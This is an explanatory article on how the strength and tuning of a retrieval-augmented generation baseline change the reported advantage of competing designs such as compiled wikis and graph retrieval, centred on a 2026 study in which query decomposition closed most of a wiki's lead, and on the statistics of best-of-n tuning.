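# How the choice of retrieval baseline changes the measured advantage of a competing AI architecture

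## Retrieval pipelines, baselines and what a comparison measures

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question, and a large language model then writes an answer from the question and those passages. Developers use RAG because a model's training data ends at some date and excludes a company's private files, and because people can check an answer against the retrieved passages.

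RAG is also the usual baseline for newer designs. A research group that proposes, for example, a graph index or a memory for AI agents runs it and a RAG system on the same questions, then reports its lead in points. That lead depends on both systems, and RAG has many adjustable parts. Two competent engineers can build RAG systems that share little beyond the basic outline.

### One question through the pipeline

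Suppose a town has a searchable collection of twenty years of council minutes and budgets, and a resident asks, "Why did the council close the Mill Lane footbridge, and what did the repair cost?" The reason is in the minutes of one meeting, and the cost is in a budget from two years later. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides a practical RAG system into seven stages, and at nearly every stage the builder must make a choice that can change the answer.

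Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into chunks, short pieces that it can index and retrieve one at a time. The builder chooses their size in tokens (words or parts of words), where the cuts may fall, and how far neighbouring chunks overlap. A small chunk matches a question precisely but may leave out context, such as the reason for a decision to close a bridge. A large chunk keeps the decision and the reason together but may also include unrelated text, such as an item on parking charges. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested chunks of 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens and recorded, for each size, whether the correct answer survived the cutting, since no retriever can find an answer that didn't. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) used a target of 512 tokens with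 an overlap of 50.

Cutting a document into chunks also often removes a chunk's connection to the document it came from, as *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026) describes in its background section. For example, a chunk that reads "The committee agreed to close it" is hard to search for because it doesn't identify the committee or what it agreed to close. Cochran's pipeline addresses this by having a language model add context to every chunk before indexing.

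Next comes the index, and with it the choice of how to search. Keyword search usually means BM25, a ranking formula that needs no neural network. Van Duijn and colleagues give it as

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁(1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)]

where the sum runs over the terms t in the question q, f is the number of times the term occurs in the chunk d, |d| is the chunk's length and avgdl the average length. IDF, inverse document frequency, is large for rare terms and small for common ones, so "footbridge" counts for far more than "council", which is on every page. The setting k₁, typically between 1.2 and 2.0, makes repetition pay less and less. In a chunk of average length with k₁ at 1.5, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two occurrences by 1.43 and ten by only 2.17. The setting b, typically 0.75, controls how much a long chunk loses for its length. So even BM25, which many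 people treat as a fixed yardstick, has two knobs.

Dense retrieval instead uses an embedding model to turn the question and each chunk into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and ranks chunks by how similar their vectors are to the question's. It can find a passage about shutting "the crossing" to pedestrians even though the passage shares almost no words with the question. BM25 is more reliable for exact names and figures. Hybrid systems run both searches and merge the two lists, often by reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each chunk by adding up the reciprocals of its ranks, so a chunk near the top of either list gets a high score. The builder picks keyword search, dense search or both, and for dense search also picks the embedding model.

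The builder also chooses the search queries. The resident's question combines two questions, so a single search on the whole sentence may return five chunks about the closure and none about the budget. Query decomposition splits the question into sub-questions and retrieves passages for each.

First-stage search is fast and rough, so many pipelines add a reranker, a model that scores the question and each chunk together and reorders the results. The reranker is too slow to run over a whole collection, so it gets only the top results from the first search. Sample code in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues fetches 200 candidates for it. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) reranks the top 100. A budget page ranked 150th in the first search would therefore reach the reranker in the textbook's pipeline but not in the paper's.

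After reranking, the system passes on only the top k passages. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of the field, writes the probability of an answer y to a question x as

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(y | x, dᵢ) × P(dᵢ | x), for i from 1 to k.

One factor is the relevance of passage dᵢ to the question, and the other is the probability that the model produces y given that passage. In principle the sum covers every document in the collection, but in practice it stops at k, so if the budget page ranks ninth and k is 8, the page contributes nothing. Van Duijn and colleagues use 8 in their sample code, and Cochran uses 5. Raising k is an obvious remedy, but it uses more tokens and gives the model more irrelevant text. The search space in *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (2025) also includes a minimum reranker score. The system drops any chunk that scores below it, but keeps the best chunk if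 none qualifies.

The pipeline in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) joins the surviving passages in document order before adding them to the prompt. Another pipeline might put the highest-ranked passages first. Sharma's survey mentions work in which passage order and prompt structure affected the model's certainty about its answers.

The last component is the reader, the language model that writes the answer. The builder chooses the model, the prompt and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the wording. *RAG-NIMBF* (2026), a framework for benchmarking RAG set-ups, uses two prompts in its experiments. One asks for a single factual sentence and includes examples, while the other omits the examples and asks for a full sentence with supporting reasoning. Given the same passages about the footbridge, these prompts would produce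 different answers, which a grader might well score differently.

A configuration is one complete setting of all these choices. The grid in *RAG-NIMBF* combines six language models with two options each for chunking strategy, chunk size, overlap, retrieval method and prompt, which gives 192 configurations with top-k fixed at 12 and the reranker off. Allowing the reranker to be on or off and k to take three values would increase the total to 1,152. The experimenters deliberately ran only a subset of the 192.

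### The designs usually set against RAG

Graph-based retrieval follows the outline of RAG but searches a graph. A language model reads each chunk and extracts entities (the footbridge, the council, a contractor) and the relations between them, which become the graph's nodes and edges. The system then retrieves nodes, relations or whole neighbourhoods, and some versions also retrieve model-written reports on clusters of related nodes. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) analysed 12 such methods in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* and found five kinds of graph and 19 retrieval operations among them.

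With a compiled wiki, a language model does most of the reading before a question is asked. In *LLM Wiki*, a note that popularised the idea, Andrej Karpathy (2026) complains that with ordinary RAG the model rediscovers everything from scratch on every question. He proposes that the model read each new source once, work it into a set of interlinked pages, and use those pages to answer later questions. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, built a system of this kind in which an agent, a language model that chooses its own next action, can search the pages, read them and follow links.

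Agent memory stores what happened in earlier conversations or tasks, such as a user's preferences or a decision made last week. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes four modules, which extract information from incoming messages, update or merge it with what the system already holds, store it, and retrieve it when a query arrives. The paper treats memory and RAG as complementary, with memory supplying the user's history and RAG supplying outside documents. The two compete when the task is to answer questions about a long past conversation, because a RAG system can index the transcript.

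In agentic search, the model issues a query, reads the results, and searches again with better terms, over several rounds. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that query a conventional retriever from agents that search the raw files directly with ordinary command-line tools such as grep, which finds exact strings.

Long-context prompting skips the search and puts the whole collection into the model's prompt, provided it fits. Chan and colleagues, whose 2024 work Cochran discusses, argue that if the collection is small enough, loading the text once and caching it removes the need for retrieval. But Samuel and colleagues write that models still lose information and hallucinate when the prompt exceeds some effective limit, which is lower than the advertised one.

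Most of these designs include their own retrieval step. A graph method starts by cutting documents into chunks, and anyone building a memory system has to decide how many records it should return. Builders of these designs face many of the same choices as someone building a RAG pipeline, plus new ones about how to build the graph or write the pages.

### Baselines, ablations and gaps

A baseline is the system researchers compare a new design against, and in this literature it is usually a RAG pipeline in one particular configuration. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, advises comparing against "the strongest reasonable alternative, not the easiest one." He also accepts a simple system as a floor, provided the comparison includes a more sophisticated one if one exists.

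An ablation changes part of a system and keeps the rest the same. Krishnamachari lists three designs: removing one component from the full system and measuring the loss, adding components to the baseline one at a time, or replacing a component with a simpler one. If a graph-based system beats RAG, the baseline comparison measures the size of the advantage but can't show whether it comes from the graph or from another difference, such as a better prompt. Removing only the graph would help to identify the cause.

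The chunking experiment in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* comes close to changing only one component, since every chunking method is tested with the same retriever, reader and prompt. Comparisons between different designs rarely isolate one component this well. Cochran's wiki and RAG system share a reader and a set of papers, but they differ in how they represent the papers, how they search and how much computation they use per question. He says he cannot attribute any difference in results to the compiled pages alone.

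An architecture is a family of systems, and an experiment runs only particular members of it. As Cochran writes, "'Wiki' and 'RAG' name families of systems, not operating points." Sources also disagree about what belongs to the RAG family. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the splitting of complex questions as part of the ordinary RAG pipeline. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) defines RAG more narrowly, with the language model playing no part in retrieval, which would exclude a pipeline whose model writes its own sub-questions. Samuel and colleagues assign sub-questions to the generation side because the language model decides what to ask. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, go further and call the choice among pipeline settings "RAG architecture search", so that changing the retrieval depth or reranking already counts as a change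 of architecture. No experiment can settle which usage is right, but the difference matters because one reader may see a strengthened baseline as better RAG and another may see it as a different design.

The gap is the competing system's score minus the baseline's score, on the same questions and with the same method of judging. Take an invented example. A competing system scores 70 out of 100 and a RAG pipeline with default settings scores 60, so the gap is 10 points. Somebody then improves the pipeline, perhaps with a reranker and query decomposition, and it scores 67. The gap is now 3. The share of the gap closed is one minus the new gap divided by the old one:

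1 − 3/10 = 0.7, or 70%.

The competing system gives the same answers as before and still scores 70. Dividing the baseline's improvement by the original gap, (67 − 60) / (70 − 60), gives the same share and shows more clearly that the change comes from RAG, because the numerator contains only RAG scores. The competing system's score appears in the denominator, so when the original gap is small, a slight difference in scores can change the share a lot. If the competing system had scored 62, the same seven-point improvement would have closed 350% of a two-point gap, and RAG would have overtaken it.

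Which of the two gaps, if either, describes the architecture?

The 10-point gap is a reasonable measure if most people who install RAG keep the defaults, because it is roughly what they would gain by switching, at least on questions like these. The 3-point gap is a better measure if the claim is that the new design can do something retrieval cannot, since changes to the RAG pipeline made up seven of the ten points. But 67 is only the best score found so far, and another change to the pipeline might raise it to 69 or 71. The 70 also comes from a single configuration. A different prompt for building the graph, or a few more turns for the agent, might have produced 74 or 66, which would have changed the gap even with the same RAG pipeline.

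## One compiled wiki measured against two retrieval baselines

Cochran's 2026 study found a real pair of gaps like the invented 10 and 3 points above. It compared one compiled wiki with two RAG pipelines on the same questions. On a ten-point scale for connecting findings across papers, the wiki led the first pipeline by 6.62 points and the second by 0.38.

### Questions, judges and registered thresholds

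The collection held 24 research papers, eight each on AI ethics and law, climate science and precision medicine. Of the 13 questions, three ask for a single fact, such as a confidence interval from the DEVOTE 3 trial. Four synthesis questions need evidence from several papers, and the other six concern changes over time, conflicts between papers, and policy. Before any system ran, Cochran predicted that eight questions would favour the wiki, three would favour RAG and two would favour neither. The four synthesis questions, which produced the largest gap in the study, were all among those he expected to favour the wiki.

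Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, compiled the wiki and wrote the answers for both systems. Two models from other companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers under the labels A and B, which a random draw assigned afresh for each question. They scored four criteria from 1 to 10:

- inter-paper mapping: how well the answer connects findings from two or more papers
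- structural integrity: whether it reads as one account or as a string of fragments
- conflict awareness: whether it names findings that contradict each other
- groundedness: whether its claims trace back to source material

Cochran publicly registered his predictions and decision rules before the grading. He predicted that on the four synthesis questions the wiki would lead by at least 2 points on each of two criteria, organisation and connecting papers. If both leads were positive but either was below 2, the prediction would count as weakly supported, and if the wiki trailed on either, the prediction would be refuted. He also predicted that RAG would at least match the wiki on groundedness for the three single-fact questions, and that the wiki would cost more to build but less to query. If the two judges ever differed by more than 2 points on a criterion, he would use the average of their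 scores instead of GPT-5.4's alone, which happened on all four criteria.

One run broke the registered order because the wiki began answering 77 minutes before the registration's timestamp. Cochran acknowledges that he could therefore have seen some of its answers before the plan was fixed. But he had frozen the questions and grading criteria 43 hours earlier, and no judge scored anything until 44 minutes after registration.

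The first RAG pipeline was more elaborate than those in many published comparisons. It expanded each question into several queries, ran both keyword and vector searches, reranked the results down to five passages, and validated those passages before the model wrote its answer. But it searched in a single round, so it couldn't use the passages it found to identify missing information and search again. The wiki agent could do something similar, since it listed the wiki's pages, chose which to open, and had up to 30 turns before it had to submit an answer.

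### The result against single-round retrieval

The wiki led by 7.5, 3.0, 7.0 and 9.0 points in the judges' average scores for connecting papers on the four synthesis questions, a mean lead of 6.625. The nine-point lead was on a question about eelgrass, for which GPT-5.4 gave the RAG answer 1 and the wiki answer 10. The wiki's leads on organisation were 1.0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Their mean of 1.625 was below the threshold of 2, so the first prediction counted as weakly supported.

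The lead on connecting papers stays between 5.83 and 7.83 when any one of the four questions is dropped, so the large gap does not depend on a single odd question. The organisation result is much less secure, because dropping one particular question raises the lead to exactly 2, which would change the verdict.

The gap depends on the type of question. On the three single-fact questions, GPT-5.4's scores for connecting papers averaged 8.0 for both systems. Across all four criteria, RAG equalled or beat the wiki on four of the 13 questions.

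RAG narrowly met the registered test for groundedness on the single-fact questions. GPT-5.4 scored it 2 points above the wiki and Gemini scored it 0.67 below, giving RAG an average lead of 0.67. On one of the three questions, GPT-5.4 gave RAG 9 and the wiki 6, while Gemini gave RAG 4 and the wiki 10.

Cochran measured how far the judges agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the answers in the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated. Over 26 answers it was 0.81 for connecting papers, 0.65 for organisation, 0.41 for conflict awareness and 0.04 for groundedness. He suggests that a criterion with a countable definition is easier to grade consistently, though four criteria are too few to establish that. The 6.62-point gap is at least in connecting papers, the criterion on which the judges agreed most, but nobody has checked whether people would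 agree with the judges.

The prediction about cost was wrong. Over 13 questions, the wiki used 1,651,357 tokens and RAG used 78,093, or about 127,000 and 6,000 per question, a ratio of 21 to 1. The wiki also took 645 times as many tokens to build, but most of those were cheap re-reads of cached text, and weighting tokens by price lowers that ratio to roughly 100. Because each wiki query also used more tokens than a RAG query, this wiki could never recover its building cost through cheaper queries.

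### The same wiki against query decomposition

Single-round retrieval is known to be weak on questions that draw on several documents, and Cochran suspected that this weakness explained part of the wiki's lead. After the main results were in, he built a second pipeline in which Claude Opus 4.7 split each question once into two to five sub-questions. The original pipeline ran on each sub-question and kept only the passages that its answer cited. The model then wrote a final answer from the pooled passages. The answer-writing prompt, collection, index, reranker and answering model stayed the same.

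Both judges then graded the new answers next to the wiki's existing ones. The quality scores below are the two judges' averages on the four synthesis questions, and the other rows cover all 13 questions.

| | Single-round RAG | RAG with decomposition | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting papers (1–10) | 3.25 | 9.50 | 9.88 |
| Organisation (1–10) | 7.88 | 9.38 | 9.50, then 9.12 |
| Query tokens | 78k | 491k | 1,651k |
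| Running time | 3.3 min | 26.8 min | 22.0 min |
| Words per answer | 385 | 604 | 740 |

For connecting papers, the arithmetic before rounding is:

gap against single-round RAG: 9.875 − 3.25 = 6.625

gap against RAG with decomposition: 9.875 − 9.50 = 0.375

share of the gap closed: 1 − 0.375/6.625 = 0.943, or about 94%

With GPT-5.4's scores alone, the gap falls by 88%, from 6.25 to 0.75. On organisation, the averaged gap falls by 115%, from 1.625 to −0.25, which puts RAG slightly ahead.

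The wiki trails the second pipeline by 0.25 on organisation, but this result is fragile. The judges graded the same wiki answers in both sessions, and the wiki's average for organisation fell from 9.50 to 9.12. Cochran rightly calculates each gap within a single session, but if the judges had repeated their first scores for the wiki, it would have led by about 0.12. Under the registered rule, a negative lead on either criterion refutes the prediction. Applied to the second pipeline, that rule would give "refuted" with the actual scores and "weakly supported" with the wiki's earlier scores. The registered verdict applies only to the first pipeline, and Cochran leaves it unchanged.

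The comparison of resource use also changes with the baseline. The wiki used 21 times as many tokens as single-round RAG but 3.4 times as many as decomposition, which itself used 6.3 times as many as single-round RAG. These totals exclude the embedding model and the reranker, which decomposition calls more often. Decomposition was also the slowest of the three systems because it handled the sub-questions one after another.

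### How much weight the 94% can bear

Each system's average for connecting papers comes from eight scores, one from each of two judges on four questions. The wiki's remaining lead of 0.375 is therefore a difference of three points in total. All three came from GPT-5.4, whose averages were 9.75 for the wiki and 9.00 for decomposition. The combined averages imply that Gemini gave both systems 10 on all four questions.

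Gemini's scores therefore could not have shown a wiki lead, however good the wiki's answers were. This is a ceiling effect: the difference shrinks because both systems score near the top of the scale. Harder questions, or a scale with more room at the top, might have left a larger gap. The ceiling alone can't explain the gap's drop from 6.62 points, since the RAG score rose by 6.25 points while the wiki's stayed the same. But it matters for the last few tenths of a point, which separate "94% closed" from, say, 80%.

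Answer length is harder to rule out as an explanation. The three systems rank in the same order by length as by score for connecting papers, and a longer answer has more room to link papers. Cochran notes that decomposition closed 94% of the score gap with 82% of the wiki's word count. But the 94% should be compared with the share of the length difference that decomposition closed, which is (604 − 385)/(740 − 385), or 62%. Neither length figure settles whether length raised the scores. The effect of length is also hard to separate from that of style, because the wiki wrote continuous prose, single-round RAG wrote bullet points with citations, and GPT-5.4's notes show a preference for unified prose.

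The decomposition run was also exploratory. Cochran chose decomposition knowing where the first pipeline had done badly, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on new questions. He did commit to three predictions before the run, including that it would close more than half of the gap, and he used one decomposition prompt without revising it. Only RAG got a second attempt, but the wiki had almost no room to score higher on these questions.

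It is also unclear which part of decomposition produced the improvement. The single-round pipeline gave the model five passages. Five sub-questions could bring in up to 25, along with several intermediate answers and more than six times the tokens. A single search that passed on 25 passages might have closed much of the gap without any sub-questions. Cochran proposes a re-run with length or retrieval budget matched, and calls it the cheapest experiment that could separate these explanations.

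The comparison between the wiki and either pipeline is even more confounded, because storage, search and computation all differ. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), a later preregistered study, addresses part of this problem by keeping the wiki architecture fixed and varying only how its contents are organised for access.

The experiment still gives fairly strong evidence that the 6.62-point lead does not measure what compiling a wiki adds beyond what retrieval can do, because a pipeline with no wiki achieved nearly all of that lead on the same questions with the same judges. This holds whether the cause was sub-questions, extra passages or longer answers, since a builder could add any of these to a RAG system. The 94% figure comes from four questions and shouldn't be generalized to other collections.

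### Citation support and a withdrawn finding

Decomposition did worse than both other systems on citation support. Cochran also had Claude Opus 4.7 break every answer into separate claims, and GPT-5.4 then compared each cited claim with the passages cited for it. GPT-5.4 rated 53.8% of single-round RAG's cited claims as supported and found no support for 12.1%. The corresponding figures were 41.5% and 7.1% for the wiki, and 32.4% and 32.0% for decomposition. Nearly all the remaining claims were partly supported. Cochran had predicted that decomposition would raise the supported rate on the two multi-hop questions, which require reasoning across papers, but on those questions it fell from 76.0% to 39.1%.

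Sources fully supported 71 of the 132 cited claims in single-round RAG's answers and 71 of the 219 in decomposition's. By this measure, decomposition added 87 cited claims without increasing the number that were fully supported. Some of the extra claims may be the links between papers that earned it high marks from the judges.

The decomposition pipeline was a stronger baseline than single-round RAG for connecting papers, where the wiki's lead almost disappeared, but a weaker one for citation support. On citation support, the wiki scored 12.3 percentage points below single-round RAG and 9.1 points above decomposition. A paper that used only one of these baselines could therefore truthfully report that the wiki's citations were better or worse, depending on which one it used.

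The first version of *Vector RAG vs LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, May 2026) reported a different citation result. In that version, the wiki's cited pages supported its claims more often than single-round RAG's did (40.2% versus 18.9%), and decomposition did not recover this advantage. Compiling therefore seemed to have a second benefit that better retrieval could not match.

That advantage came from a scoring script that cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters before passing it to GPT-5.4. RAG cited chunks of about 2,500 characters, while the wiki cited page excerpts of about 430, so the cut removed evidence for 128 of single-round RAG's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki's 241. When Cochran ran the scoring again on full passages, 57 of the 132 RAG verdicts changed and the supported rate rose from 18.9% to 53.8%. He also repeated the scoring with the cut in place to measure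 how much GPT-5.4's verdicts vary between runs, and only 19 changed. The missing text accounts for most of the difference. He withdrew the finding and his explanation for it, which was that compiling puts evidence into a form that matches claims.

Cochran found the error by having two annotators label the same 100 claims from single-round RAG and the wiki, without telling them that the study compared two systems. The annotators agreed with each other on whether a claim was supported in 94 cases. GPT-5.4's original verdicts matched one annotator's in 54 cases and the other's in 50, and its corrected verdicts matched in 69 and 65. Cochran had decided in advance to require at least 70% agreement, along with a minimum score on a statistic that adjusts for chance agreement. The corrected scorer did not meet this standard against either annotator. Both annotators found 78% of RAG's sampled claims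 supported, while one found 78% of the wiki's supported and the other 86%. These results do not establish an advantage in citation support for either system.

Decomposition's low figure needs the same caution because it comes from a scorer that is stricter than people about partial support, and the annotators saw none of decomposition's claims. The wiki's result is also limited because its citations point to wiki pages that a model wrote, so a claim can match its cited page perfectly even if the page misreports the original paper.

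### Other wiki comparisons and their baselines

Other researchers compared compiled wikis with RAG in 2026 and reached different verdicts. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) comes closest to Cochran's first result, with a wiki beating vector RAG on 59 questions. The wiki's lead was about three times larger on questions that combined several pages than on single-topic ones. The RAG index held only 21 vectors, and the result comes from one run. The larger lead could mean that synthesis questions expose a weakness in simple search, or that compiling helps with synthesis. Separating these explanations would take a second baseline like Cochran's.

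Bailing Zhang's comparison used 28 questions about grant policies at Chinese universities. As Cochran describes it, one model wrote the answers for both systems, and the RAG baseline searched with BM25. The wiki led on citation recall by 0.242 to 0.095 and gave the model only a fraction as much text at query time. That reverses Cochran's result on token use. Zhang's system retrieved finished wiki pages, whereas Cochran's agent used tokens at every step of its browsing, so the tokens needed to query a wiki can depend on how the model reaches its pages. Cochran's baseline also differed from Zhang's by adding vector search and a reranker. Because the studies also used different documents, questions, models and measures, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from any one difference.

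*WiCER* (Huerta, 2026) put the whole collection into the prompt of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with no browsing or page retrieval, and cached the processed text for reuse. On 240 questions about 30 insurance and estate-planning articles, this scored 4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for RAG. Huerta counts the articles as an already compiled wiki, but human editors wrote them, so the result is little evidence about wikis that a language model compiles.

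The plain RAG baseline cut the articles into chunks of 1,800 characters, ran a vector search with a small embedding model, and passed on the top five chunks without reranking. For 18 of the 240 questions, those five chunks didn't include the right article, and Huerta traces all 14 of RAG's lowest-scoring answers to such misses. The other 226 answers averaged about 4.27. If a stronger search had found the right articles for those 14 questions, and the new answers had scored the same as the rest, RAG's overall average would also have been 4.27. That would have cut the gap by roughly two thirds, from 0.30 to 0.11. No one has run that version, and a reranker might fix only some of the failures.

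The same plain RAG pipeline scored higher than the full-text system on a larger test. Huerta used 17 topics with 80 unedited documents and 400 questions each. On the 15 topics that fitted into the model's prompt, RAG averaged 3.64 and the full-text system 3.47. RAG scored higher on 13 of these topics and tied on the other two. In 557 cases the full-text system got the lowest score while RAG scored 4 or 5, although both prompts contained the needed passage. A larger model might have found more of those passages, so the result may be due to Llama 3.1 8B as much as to long prompts.

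Wikis that Claude Sonnet compiled from those documents did much worse, averaging between 2.14 and 2.32. The model cut far more than instructed, keeping 35% of the text when asked to keep 75% and removing many answers. Huerta then tested each wiki with one question per document, found the facts behind the worst failures, and compiled again with instructions to preserve them. This raised the average to 3.18, still below plain RAG, even though the refined wikis had the advantage of being scored on the same 80 questions per topic that had guided the repairs.

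## How baseline strength and unequal tuning change a measured gap

In Cochran's study, the wiki's lead for connecting papers fell from 6.62 points to 0.38, although the wiki did not change. A gap can also change because one system had more tuning attempts, or because scores are close to the limit of the scale. Invented numbers make it easier to see how large these effects can be.

### Overlapping gains

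Suppose a weak RAG baseline answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A competing system answers the same 60 and 20 more, so it scores 80 and leads by 20 points. An engineer then tunes the baseline, perhaps by adding a reranker, and it answers 15 more questions correctly. The baseline now scores 75, and the lead shrinks to 5 points.

The competing system also repairs 12 of those 15 questions. That leaves eight questions that only the competing system gets right and three that only the tuned baseline gets right, so the gap is again 8 − 3 = 5. It would be 5 however many repairs the two systems shared.

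The overlap reduces what the new idea would add to a good pipeline. If a combined system repairs every question that either system repairs, it scores 60 + 15 + 20 − 12 = 83, because 12 of the questions are repaired by both systems and should be counted only once. The new idea therefore adds 20 points to the weak baseline but only 8 to the tuned one.

| Repairs in common | Gap between the two systems | Score of the combined system | Value of the new idea on the tuned baseline |
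|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 20 |
| 12 | 5 | 83 | 8 |
| 15 | 5 | 80 | 5 |

An improvement is additive if a gain found on a weak baseline also appears in full on a strong one, as in the first row. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) raised the problem of non-additive gains in search engines. Gains are likely to overlap when two changes address the same weakness. For example, query decomposition and a compiled wiki can both help with questions whose evidence is spread over several documents. Real combinations can do worse than the table suggests if the parts interfere with each other, or better if some questions need both.

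A 20-point lead over the weak baseline therefore overstates the gain for both a buyer and a team that already has a well-tuned pipeline. The buyer is choosing between two finished systems that differ by 5 points, and the team would gain 8 points by adding the new component.

### When a stronger baseline should leave the gap intact

If the competing system doesn't change, the gap falls by as much as the baseline's score rises. The gap widens only if upgrading the baseline lowers that score, which can happen because an upgrade may improve one score and reduce another. For example, decomposition made RAG better at connecting papers but lowered its citation support.

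If both systems get the upgrade, the gap changes by the difference between their improvements. Upgrading both is often possible because most competing designs also retrieve text and use a reader. A reader that makes fewer mistakes with dates might add six points to each system and leave the gap unchanged, as expected when an upgrade fixes failures unrelated to the new design.

The gap should widen when the new design depends on the upgraded part. Suppose a system must find the right passages and then connect them correctly, and the two steps succeed independently. Both systems find the passages for 60% of questions. When they do, the baseline connects them correctly 50% of the time and the competing system 80%.

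baseline: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

competing system: 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%

If both systems instead use a better retriever that finds the passages for 90% of questions, the scores become 45% and 72%, and the gap grows from 18 points to 27. The new design is better at connecting passages, but this only helps when the retriever finds them. A weak retriever in both systems can therefore make a new design's advantage look smaller than it is.

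### The best of several tries

Researchers often try many configurations and report the best one. The best of 20 tries will usually beat the best of two, even if the designs are equally good. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for the size of this effect. Let V be the score of a randomly chosen configuration on the validation questions, which researchers set aside for development, and let V*ₙ be the highest score among n independent tries. The highest score is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, so

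P(V*ₙ ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

and the expected best score is

E[V*ₙ] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the possible scores. The expression in brackets is the probability that the best of n tries scores exactly v. In practice, researchers estimate P(V ≤ v) by the share of their tried configurations that scored v or less. If four configurations scored 56, 59, 61 and 64, the brackets for n = 2 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best of two tries is 61.6. For n = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, 60.

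When scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score from several tries is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The reference table *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives this multiple as 1.163 for five tries and 1.867 for 20. If the configurations of two designs both average 60 with a standard deviation of 3, and the competing system gets 20 tries, its expected best score is 60 + 3 × 1.867 = 65.6.

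| Tries for the baseline | Baseline's expected best | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 61.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 63.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 64.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 0.0 |

If two systems are equally good but the baseline gets only one tuning try, its competitor appears to lead by 5.6 points. The first few tries matter most, and giving the baseline five removes over 60% of this false lead. Real cases will differ from this calculation, which treats each try as a random draw. Somebody usually chose the default setting because it worked reasonably well, so the false lead is smaller when the baseline uses it. Engineers who learn from each failed try may also improve faster than random search would.

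Dodge and colleagues found that the winner of a comparison can depend on how many tuning tries each model gets. On a sentiment classification task, logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 tries, and a convolutional neural network was ahead with more. They also re-ran a published comparison of four models on SciTail, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The model the dataset's creators proposed needed about 20 tries to match its published accuracy, and the simplest baseline needed two. With more tries, every model did substantially better than its published score, and the leader changed with the number of tries.

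Researchers disagree about how to estimate the expected best. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimate is too low on average because it can count the same configuration twice, as in a pair of 56 and 56. Their unbiased alternative uses only pairs of different configurations, which would give 62.2 instead of 61.6 in the example above. In one of their simulations, the original estimate put the wrong text classifier ahead. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased estimate varies more from one set of trials to the next. When they compared two sentiment classifiers, it picked the wrong one more often than the original did, so they still recommend the original.

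Readers can't apply either estimate to a paper that omits the number of tuning tries. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that only 10% reported it.

### Real differences and lucky questions

A configuration can come top because it is better or because it happens to suit the questions used to choose it. The standard deviation of 3 in the example could contain both. Suppose the configurations' true quality has a standard deviation of 2.4, and luck that differs between configurations has one of 1.8. Together they give 3, since 2.4² + 1.8² = 3². The best of 20 still scores 65.6 on the questions that selected it. If both parts follow normal distributions, its expected score on new questions is

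60 + 5.6 × 2.4² / (2.4² + 1.8²) = 63.6.

A held-out test, which uses questions that played no part in choosing the configuration, removes the two points of luck on average. The other 3.6 points remain because the chosen configuration really is better than the average one. The architectures are equal by construction, so those points don't reflect a difference between them. A paper can therefore use its test set correctly and still report a lead that comes entirely from trying more configurations.

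In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) retested their own software, Orcetra, which searches for a good prediction model for a table of data. It had appeared to beat two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, with a limit of 60 seconds per dataset. But it chose its winning model on the test data, and it overran the time limit, taking a median of 120 seconds against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. When they corrected both faults and re-ran 143 datasets, the share on which Orcetra came first fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Its remaining leads over the two tools were indistinguishable from chance.

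The paper scored the same searches under both selection rules on 104 datasets to isolate the effect of choosing on the test data. Orcetra's win rate was 37.5% when it chose on the test data and 32.7% when it chose on separate validation data, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. The paper attributes most of the rest of the fall in win rate to unequal computing time. That is plausible, but the paper infers it from the part of the fall that the selection rule doesn't explain, without an experiment that changed only the time.

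Choosing candidates on the test data inflated accuracy by an average of 0.27 points at the largest search size examined, compared with about 1.30 predicted by a formula that treats each candidate's luck as independent. The inflation was smaller partly because every candidate was scored on the same test examples, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together. The same effect should reduce inflation for RAG configurations graded on the same questions. Even so, 0.27 points can change which system wins a close comparison, and Orcetra's median lead on the original classification datasets was only 0.10.

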